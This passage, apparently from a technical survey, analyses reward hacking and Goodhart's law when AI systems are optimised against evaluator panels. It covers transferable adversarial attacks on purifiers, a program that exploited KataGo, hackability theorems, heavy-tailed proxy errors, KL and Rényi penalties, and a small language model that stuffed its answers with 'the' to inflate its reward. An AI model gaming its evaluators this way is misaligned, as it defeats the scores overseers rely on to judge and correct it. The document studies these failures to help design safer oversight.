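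Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found a similar pattern in purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Attacks built against one purifier succeeded an average of 80.4 percent of the time against others that used filtering, compression or generative models, even though no pixel value could change by more than 4 on a scale of 255. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, but that was not sufficient for attacks to transfer well, since those built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. Wang and colleagues also caution that many earlier tests of transfer allowed changes four times as large, which can damage an image enough that many models misclassify it without any shared weakness.

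*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness directly by estimating how many different altered versions of an input an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. In tests on handwritten digits, attackers needed more versions to fool pools that mixed different architectures than to fool pools of near-identical models. The researchers then trained 20 diverse models further on labels from a single teacher model. Afterward, an attacker needed substantially fewer versions to fool 85 percent of the pool, with no noticeable change in how easily an attack fooled each model alone. A developer who tested evaluators one by one could therefore miss a growing shared weakness. The paper also reports lower estimates for pools of language models trained on a common teacher's outputs than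 for the models they started from.

Weak transfer does not guarantee safety against a search that can adapt. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won 97 percent of games against KataGo after training with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Without further training, it won only about 3 percent of games against two other strong Go programs. But a Go player on the team adapted the strategy by trial and error, and after a few games could frequently beat one of them. The same analysis rates the risk of exploitation highest when developers train a system directly on another model's scores, because training then rewards any output that fools the scorer. Low transfer rates protect a panel less when the optimizer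 keeps receiving the panel's own scores than when a trick was discovered elsewhere.

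## The view that almost every proxy can be hacked

Unlike the argument about shared flaws, a stronger position does not depend on how hard an optimizer searches. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, when a system can adjust its behaviour gradually, for almost every proxy some change improves the proxy but makes the true outcome worse. If the result also applies to panels, adding evaluators cannot remove the danger entirely unless their combined score ranks behaviour exactly as the true goal does.

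### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The proof is about policies, not single outputs. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state a system can encounter. Skalse and colleagues represent a policy π by its visit counts: F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. A reward function R gives a number to each combination of state and action. The policy's expected return is

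J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of the possible answers, and the return is the average score. Each policy is thus a point in space, and the return is a linear function of that point.

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

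J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. A pair is plainly unhackable if the two are equivalent or if one of them is trivial. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that every other pair is hackable if the set of policies contains an open set. For each policy in an open set, the set also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

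The reason is geometric. Each non-trivial reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest, among the possible changes (probabilities must still add up to 1, for example). Let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors in these directions for two reward functions, and θ the angle between them. A small step along u₁ − u₂ changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the first return rises and the second falls, and an open set has room for a small enough step. If θ is zero, the two returns rise and fall together everywhere, so the reward functions are equivalent.

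Tasks with several steps complicate the proof because blending two policies' action probabilities does not blend their visit counts. In a hallway, for example, tossing a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" gives different visit counts from tossing it at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that small changes in the action probabilities can still move the visit counts in every permitted direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns, a method that also works for errors in a system's model of its environment.

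The theorem still applies if a developer considers only policies that score well on the proxy, which are the ones training is likely to produce. The policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score contain an open set, and so do the policies that are almost deterministic, so the theorem covers both groups.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two counted rooms, and it can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true value can't fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other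 two rooms, which is truly worth more.

Whether ignoring differences in value does harm also depends on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The proxy that omits only the kitchen stops being safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, for a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. If it instead never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, the proxy score rises to 0.5 and the true value falls to 0.5. Without randomness, the proxy score could only rise by at least a whole room, which was enough to make up for a lost kitchen. With randomness, it can rise by any fraction of a room while the robot still loses the whole kitchen. The random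 case is the relevant one for reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the probabilities of a language model's answers.

### Finite sets of policies

Best-of-N selection instead chooses from a finite pool of finished answers, and the theory is more favorable for finite sets. By the corrected form of Theorem 2 in Skalse and colleagues, if a finite set of policies has visit counts that do not all lie on one line, then every true reward function has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

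*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added the condition about the line. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, and two points always lie on a line. Suppose the pool contains only answers A and B, and A is better. A non-trivial proxy either ranks A first, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or ranks B first, which makes it hackable. If the pool also contains C, which is worse than B, a proxy can rank A first and tie B with C, which loses information but never reverses a ranking.

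The proof also relies on ties. It gradually turns the true reward function towards its opposite and stops when two policies with previously different returns first tie. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but this construction starts from the true reward function, which the developer does not have. A proxy found another way must not reverse the order of any pair in the pool. A pool of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, and a pool of 1,000 contains 499,500.

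### From one proxy to a panel

Skalse and colleagues compare a single proxy with the true reward. The extensions to panels that follow are not in their paper, but each takes only a few steps to derive.

A weighted sum of reward functions is also a reward function, and its return is the weighted sum of their returns. Theorem 1 therefore applies to the mean of k proxies. It also applies to any other rule that combines the evaluators' verdicts on an output into one number, such as the lowest score or the uncertainty-penalized score. Averaging proxies with independent errors shrinks the angle θ between the mean and the true reward, but the angle reaches zero only if the errors cancel exactly on every possible output, up to a constant or a multiple of the true value.

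A developer could also average each proxy over the whole policy first and then take the lowest of the k averages. This minimum is not a linear function of the visit counts, so Theorem 1 does not cover it directly. However, if one proxy has strictly the lowest average, it remains the lowest after any small enough change to the policy. The minimum therefore equals that proxy throughout an open region, and Theorem 1 applies there. Suppose each room has its own proxy, and the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and each of the other two rooms with probability 0.9. Changing these probabilities to 0.6 for the attic and 0.7 for each of the others raises the lowest score from 0.5 to 0.6, but the expected number of clean rooms falls from 2.3 to 2.0.

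Another option is not to combine the scores at all and to allow a change only if it lowers none of them. Let d be the change in visit counts. The rule allows d if Rᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every proxy i, where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the true reward is a sum of the proxies with weights cᵢ that are zero or positive, then

R · d = c₁(R₁ · d) + … + c_k(R_k · d) ≥ 0,

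so no allowed change can lower the true return. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, supplies the converse. If no such weights exist, some direction d lowers the true return and none of the proxies, and in an open set the policy can take a small step in that direction. The rule therefore protects the true reward exactly when that reward is a non-negative combination of the proxies, ignoring any terms that are the same for all policies.

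With one proxy per room, the rule protects every true reward that gives the rooms non-negative values, and the developer does not need to know those values. By contrast, the mean is equivalent to the true reward only if its weights are in the right proportions, so an equal-weight mean fails when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3. If the developer removes the kitchen proxy, however, the rule lets the robot stop cleaning the kitchen, because doing so lowers neither remaining score. A second attic proxy would not help, because no combination of attic and bedroom scores gives the kitchen any weight.

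The rule that provides this protection also blocks some improvements. It only rejects changes and does not maximize anything. If the robot has time for one room and currently cleans the attic, worth 1, the rule forbids switching to the kitchen, worth 3, because the attic score would fall. The more proxies a panel has, the more improvements like this the rule blocks.

### Proxies that leave something out

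The missing kitchen is a simple case of the general problem studied in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. The optimizer may take any route that eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit.

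If this process settles in some final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could give up a little more of that attribute and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. This outcome need not be bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that makes it bad. For every level of utility u, the states that are affordable and worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. Diminishing returns in every attribute can ensure this. The condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, for any u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

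Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and the designers choose revenue and engagement as the proxy because these are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

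A calculation that is not in the paper shows the effect of having more attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of J attributes, optimization divides the resources equally among those J. Each of them reaches 10/√J, and total utility ends at 10√J.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility | Change from a start worth 18 | Change from a start worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
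| 1 | 10.0 | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −3.9 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −0.7 | +5.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |

Each attribute added to the proxy reduces the damage, although from the better starting point only the complete set avoids a loss. Adding evaluators that measure attributes already in the proxy does not reduce the damage. For example, averaging a thousand independent measurements of revenue and engagement would estimate those two attributes very precisely but would still omit the missing ones.

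The last column is relevant to Neth's objection, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, that the theorem guarantees a loss only if omitted attributes can fall low enough, and that in practice their lower limits may prevent this. In Neth's example, utility is happiness plus beauty and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimizing the proxy gives a utility of about 4.25, which is worse than a start with 3 units of each but better than a start with 2 units of each. Neth also objects that the condition on states excludes any utility function with a floor, although proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

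Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If proxy optimization then settles in a final state, that state must be worse than today's. Actual Balance is easier to check in a real case than the original condition. For example, a university department that rewards publication counts need only ask whether any number of papers could make up for a complete loss of significance. The result still concerns only the final state, and Neth notes that it does not show how soon the decline begins.

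A proxy that can change may not need to cover every attribute at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy with only two attributes can lead to the best possible state if the designers keep replacing it. Each version must contain the attribute that currently adds the most utility per unit of resources and the one that adds the least, and the system must leave the others unchanged. In the recommendation example, this means repeatedly trading some of the largest attribute for some of the smallest until all four equal 5. Neth replies that to do this, designers would have to be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and they would then hardly need a proxy.

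### How many changes are harmful, and how harmful

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict." It counts a pair as hackable if a harmful change exists, even though an optimizer may never make it. It also covers cases of little concern, such as complex behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue that outcome. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings, and they observe that developers had so far usually avoided the problem with some care. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are not safe to optimize, and recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimization.

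Under the definition, a panel of 100 excellent proxies and a single poor one are both hackable. To see how much they differ, suppose that the true value and the errors of k proxies all vary independently and by the same amount across a very large number of possible answers. If we make small random changes to the answers' probabilities and keep only those that raise the mean score, the share that lower the true value is θ/180°, where tan θ = 1/√k. With one proxy, this share is 25 percent.

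Allowing a change only if no proxy falls does far better. Let v be the change in true value and xᵢ the change in proxy i's error. The rule allows the change if v is greater than −xᵢ for every i, which means v is the largest of the k + 1 independent draws v, −x₁, …, −xₖ. This happens with probability 1/(k + 1). The largest draw is negative only if all of them are, so 1/2^(k+1) of the allowed changes are harmful.

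| Proxies | Harmful share of changes that raise the mean | Harmful share of changes that lower no proxy | Share of all changes that lower no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 15% | 3% | 20% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.0008% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | less than 1 in 10^30 | 1% |

Independent errors therefore make a panel safer, even though no panel in the table is unhackable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the harmful share for the mean never falls below 18 percent, however many proxies the developer adds. All these figures describe random changes, and an optimizer that has learned where the errors lie will find harmful changes more often.

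The possible harm also has a simple limit. Suppose the panel's average error is at most B in either direction for every policy. When the system moves from π to π′, the rise in the mean score plus the fall in true value equals the error at π′ minus the error at π, so it cannot exceed 2B. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this argument to bound the harm from inaccurate models of an environment, and it works equally well for inaccurate rewards. However, B must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the most overrated answer.

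Even so, B can be finite for a panel of independent judges. There are 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the selection bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 1,082. If the judges' errors are independent and normal, a panel of roughly 2,200 would keep its expected largest error over all these answers to one standard deviation of a single judge's error. The panel would still be hackable, but only slightly. This calculation also fails if the judges share errors.

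### Correlation as a standard for proxies

Because Skalse and colleagues' definition is so strict, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes one based on how designers choose proxies. Designers usually have typical behaviour in mind and pick a measure that tracks the goal for that behaviour. The new definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

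This solves two problems. First, the exact opposite of the true reward no longer counts as a proxy, so bad results from optimizing it don't count as reward hacking. The two judges in the earlier example whose mean ranked answers in reverse order would fail the test for the same reason. Second, a mediocre policy has not hacked its proxy as long as it does better than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model trained with human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the cars drive roughly as people do. In all four settings, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy.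 When reinforcement learning optimized the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level.

In the simplest case, a positive correlation between score and true value under the base policy guarantees that optimization raises the average true value at first. This case is the ideal solution under a KL penalty, with λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. As λ increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the current policy. At λ = 0 the current policy is the base policy, so the covariance is positive and the true value rises. At larger λ, the policy may put most of its weight on answers that the base policy almost never gave, so the covariance may no longer be positive.

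In an invented variant of the earlier case with a rare, overrated output, half of a model's answers have a true value of 0 and a score of 0, and nearly all the rest have a true value of 1 and a score of 1. One answer in 1,000 has a true value of −1 and a score of 5. The correlation between score and true value is 0.93. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the average true value from 0.50 to 0.97, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 lowers it to −0.26. The average falls below 0.50 at around 290 answers, a threshold that cannot be calculated from the correlation alone.

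Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine the correlation with a limit on how far the policy moves from the base policy. They measure this distance by the χ² divergence. For single answers, this is the average of (q/p − 1)² under the base policy, where p and q are an answer's probabilities before and after optimization. They prove that the proxy reward minus a penalty based on this divergence gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a higher correlation permits a smaller penalty. For tasks with several steps, they penalize changes in the states and actions the policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only its choices of action. In every environment they tested, penalizing changes in visits led to a higher true reward than penalizing changes in action choices.

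For single answers, a bound of this kind follows in two steps. Split the true value into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can shift the average of the remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². If σ is the standard deviation of the true value and Δ is the rise in the proxy, measured in the proxy's own standard deviations, then

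rise in true value ≥ σ × (rΔ − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

Laidlaw and colleagues do not apply this bound to a panel, but it can be used to calculate how many proxies a panel needs to guarantee an improvement. Suppose the k errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true value, and each has the same variance as the true value. The right-hand side is then positive whenever Δ is greater than √χ²/√k. For best-of-N with no repeated answers, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. If the mean scores are roughly normal, the panel needs 3 proxies for a pool of 16, 48 for a pool of 1,000 and about 21,000 for a pool of a million. With an error correlation of 0.39, no number of proxies is enough to guarantee an improvement from a pool larger than 18.

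These requirements grow almost in proportion to the size of the pool, while those of the earlier selection bound grow only with its logarithm. The two bounds guarantee different things, but the gap comes mainly from their assumptions about extreme errors. Unlike the selection bound, the correlation bound must also cover a panel that is accurate on nearly every answer and very wrong on a few. So losing the correlation bound's guarantee does not mean that the true value will fall, as the earlier example with normal errors showed.

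## The view that the result depends on the shape of the errors

A fourth group of researchers focuses on how often very large errors occur. They find that the same search can either keep improving the true value or end up not improving it at all, depending on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) start with one proxy whose error X is independent of V. They treat optimization as conditioning, discarding every output that scores below a threshold t and then raising t.

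If V and X are both standard normal, a score of 8 is about 9 million times more likely to come from V = 4 and X = 4 than from V = 0 and X = 8. Fewer than one in a hundred draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five, so each further step in a single component is very unlikely. High scores therefore come from outputs where both V and X contribute, which is why more search kept raising V in the earlier example with a million candidates.

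Now suppose that both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. A score of 100 that splits evenly between V and X is about 63 times less likely than one that comes entirely from a single component. Very high scores come almost entirely from either V or X, and if X has the heavier tail, they nearly always come from X. For tails of the form exp(−x^c), very high scores change from being shared between V and X to coming mostly from one of them as c falls below 1, the value for the exponential distribution.

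### When selection achieves nothing

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for independent V and X under three conditions. V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which means that for two independent draws

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞,

so a large sum almost always comes from one large draw. Finally, V must have a much lighter tail than X, in the sense that for some p > 1

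t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so in the limit the selected outputs are, on average, no better than unselected ones.

The proof uses the fact that an output worth v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so selection weights the probability of v by P(X ≥ t − v). Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x³ for large x. An output worth 2 is then 1.95 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as an output worth 0, but only 1.06 times as likely at a threshold of 100 and 1.006 times at 1,000. With standard normal errors, it is about 80 million times as likely at a threshold of 10, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises.

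Kwa and colleagues then split the values of V at −h, h and t − h, where h grows slowly with t. Between −h and h, the advantage is so close to 1 that the distribution of V barely changes. Values below −h are rare, and selection makes them rarer. Values between h and t − h pass only if the error is also fairly large, and subexponential tails make that combination unlikely. Values above t − h can pass with little error, but they are much rarer than errors of the same size.

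The converse requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, which holds for normal errors. Under this condition, if V has a finite mean but no upper limit, its average among the passing outputs rises without limit. For any level c, outputs worth less than c need at least one more unit of error to pass than outputs worth more than c + 1. That extra unit becomes arbitrarily improbable as t rises, so almost all passing outputs are eventually worth at least c.

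Independence also limits the damage. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical sequel by Thomas and Kwa, shows that selection on V + X can never make the average V worse than random. For any fixed error x, selection keeps the outputs with V ≥ t − x, and discarding the lowest values cannot reduce an average. One reader objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for a return to the starting point. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another. They added that extremal errors probably matter more overall, but that they had meant to study regressional ones.

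Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for pools of up to 65,536 candidates. V had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and true value. With normal errors, V kept rising as the pool grew. With log-normal errors or errors from a Student t-distribution, which has power-law tails, V usually peaked at a pool size of around 100 to 1,000 and then fell. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has even heavier tails, V never rose noticeably above its average.

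### Why a KL penalty does not prevent this

One might expect a KL penalty to prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that it need not. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, however high a target M and however small a number ε, another distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. One can construct it by raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, and the divergence is at most roughly

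(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose again that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above one million from 10^−18 to 1 in 10,000 increases the average score by 150, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats from the original distribution. With standard normal scores, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08. The average true value hardly changes, because 99.99 percent of the outputs are the same as before and the rest score highly because of error. The theorem extends to language models because a model generates text one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text.

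The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve V. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or steers it towards a target. To test this, they trained a small language model with a target of 0.5 nats, using a reward model's score as V and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The model eventually filled its answers with "the", and the proxy score exceeded a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, but it causes problems when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system trained on clipped profits has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

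Independent normal errors do not cause this problem. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal solution's factor of exp(score/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so V improves as much as it would under a perfect measure with the same β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the errors are light-tailed and independent, weakening the penalty raises an unbounded V without limit. The argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average for every β. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, and with them the ideal solution does not exist when β is too small.

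Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence used in the correlation bound. In the example above it is about 23 nats, compared with 0.003 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise. The guarantee does not cover V, but in their experiments the proxy agreed better with a reference reward under a Rényi penalty than under a KL penalty.

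### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

Further selection can become useless long before V returns to its average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* therefore studies the correlation between the score and V among only the highest-scoring outputs. Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

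Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponential, the average V among passing outputs rises with the threshold until the threshold reaches 1, then stays constant. Exponential errors that pass a given level exceed it by the same average amount whatever the level, so raising the threshold beyond 1 does not favour any value of V. If the errors have a power-law tail, the average V among passing outputs rises and then falls back to the average for all outputs. For example, if P(X > x) falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 10, passing outputs worth 0 score 15 on average, while those worth 1 score 14.5. The outputs worth 0 need larger errors to pass, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds that amount on average.

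Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula for the limit in best-of-N selection when V is bounded. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density eventually falls. As the pool grows, the winner's expected true value approaches

E[V × exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)].

For normal errors λ is infinite, and the limit is the best possible value. For power-law errors λ is zero, and the limit is the ordinary average. The Laplace distribution, which is exponential on both sides, has a finite, positive λ. If half of all answers are correct, the limit is 73 percent correct for Laplace errors with scale 1 and 88 percent for scale 1/2.

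Seeing this limit may take an enormous pool. Gui and colleagues simulated errors that followed t-distributions, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, V had clearly fallen by the time the pool reached 512 candidates. With 30, V was still rising at 512, although it must eventually return to its average. Gui and colleagues prove that a finite pool can never rule out a later decline, because best-of-N with N candidates provides almost no information about outputs much rarer than 1 in N.

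*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reports numerical calculations with log-normal errors in which V rose, fell and then rose to a new high, but it warns that these calculations may be unreliable. Any second rise must end in another fall, because log-normal errors meet the conditions of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues.

If V and X both have power-law tails, a very high score is good evidence of high value if V has the heavier tail, and of a large error if X does. The same paper suggests that feedback loops can produce heavy-tailed errors. It simulates a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the designers' measure and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. But the version that scored best on the designers' measure had a real satisfaction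 score of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

### When errors depend on the true value

Thomas and Kwa doubt that V and X are independent in practice. For example, when humans rate AI-written research plans, more ambitious plans could do more good or harm and are also harder to judge, so the spreads of V and X would grow together. Another commenter found independence implausible because extreme errors do not behave like random noise.

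Kwa and colleagues show that dependence can undo the benefit of light tails. In their example, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every value of V and exact for the best outputs. But error can raise the scores of mediocre outputs, sometimes by a lot. Among outputs that score at least 6, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one.

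They state that the average V among the selected outputs tends to 0, but the limit is 1. An output worth 1 needs slightly less error to pass than any other mediocre output, and with normal errors this small difference means that outputs worth 1 eventually make up almost all of those selected. The average first rises to about 0.74, then drops to about 0.3, then climbs slowly towards 1. Their main point still holds, since independent normal errors of the same size would let V rise without limit.

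The result can also be worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on V, extreme selection leads to the value of V at which the spread is widest. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, extreme selection picks the worst outputs. In one simulated case where this kind of error made V decline, the proxy still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83 percent of the time.

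*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline begins if answers are either correct or wrong. Let correct answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones have the wider spread, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at a pool size of roughly

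N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, N* is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers N* to about 7.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops independence for two other cases. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance c, the average V of the outputs that score above a high threshold m is approximately

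m × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

If the true value V varies more than the error X, V rises without limit as optimization strengthens, whatever the covariance between them. The correlation between score and V among the top outputs still falls to zero, which the paper calls benign because V keeps improving. If X varies more than V, V can fall instead. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, outputs that score above 8 have an average V of about −2.

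In the paper's other case, V is exponential with mean 1 and outputs of low value tend to have very large errors, so selection drives V down to its minimum of zero. The paper calls this outcome "strong", a narrower use of the word than applying it to any negative correlation. The paper also finds that V falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail, but this is because fewer outputs then pass a given threshold. Under the paper's formulas, the average V is about 0.01 among the top 1 percent of outputs and about 0.0001 among the top 0.01 percent, whatever the tail.

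Checking the mean and variance of the errors would miss some of these dangers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs errors with mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but with heavier tails where V is lower. Selection then drives the average V towards minus infinity.

### Why reward models with light tails still fail

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 random token sequences. The larger, with 7 billion, did the same for 16,000 sequences written by a language model, but the distribution of its scores for random sequences was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found sequences that were extremely improbable and scored only moderately well. Producing the best of them 1 percent of the time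 would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence, a much smaller gain per nat than plain selection gives.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of value. But the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and value, since optimizing a policy for large errors may also produce features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might have found heavy tails in the models they tested, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier tails.

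Evidence from Gui and colleagues fits the first explanation but does not settle the matter. Across 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 answers per question, failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, one reward model received the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked with a pool of 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The decline was no longer significant when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing information alone does not explain it. The unusual format seems to have made the model overrate some wrong answers, an error that depends on the output rather than a heavy tail of independent noise.

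### The mean and the minimum of heavy-tailed errors

These results concern a single score. The extension to k proxies below is a derivation that does not appear in the papers. Suppose that the proxies have independent, symmetric errors, that these are also independent of V, and that for large x

P(X > x) ≈ x^(−a).

The mean error exceeds x if the errors add up to more than kx. For heavy tails, the likeliest way for this to happen is that a single error exceeds kx while the others stay small, and any of the k errors can be that one. The probability is therefore about

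k × (kx)^(−a) = k^(1−a) × x^(−a).

If the exponent a is above 1, averaging makes very large errors rarer by a constant factor but does not change a. With a = 3 and k = 10, they become 100 times rarer, so a search through 100 times as many candidates cancels the benefit. If a = 1, averaging does not help, and if a is below 1, it makes very large errors more common.

The minimum exceeds x only if every error does. This has probability x^(−ka), so the exponent is now k times as large. The median lies between these two rules. For nine proxies, it exceeds x only if at least five errors do. The table shows, for a = 3, how many candidates a search needs on average to find an aggregate error above a given size.

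| Aggregate score | Error above 10 | Error above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Mean of 10 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Median of 9 | 8 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Minimum of 10 | 10^30 | 10^60 |

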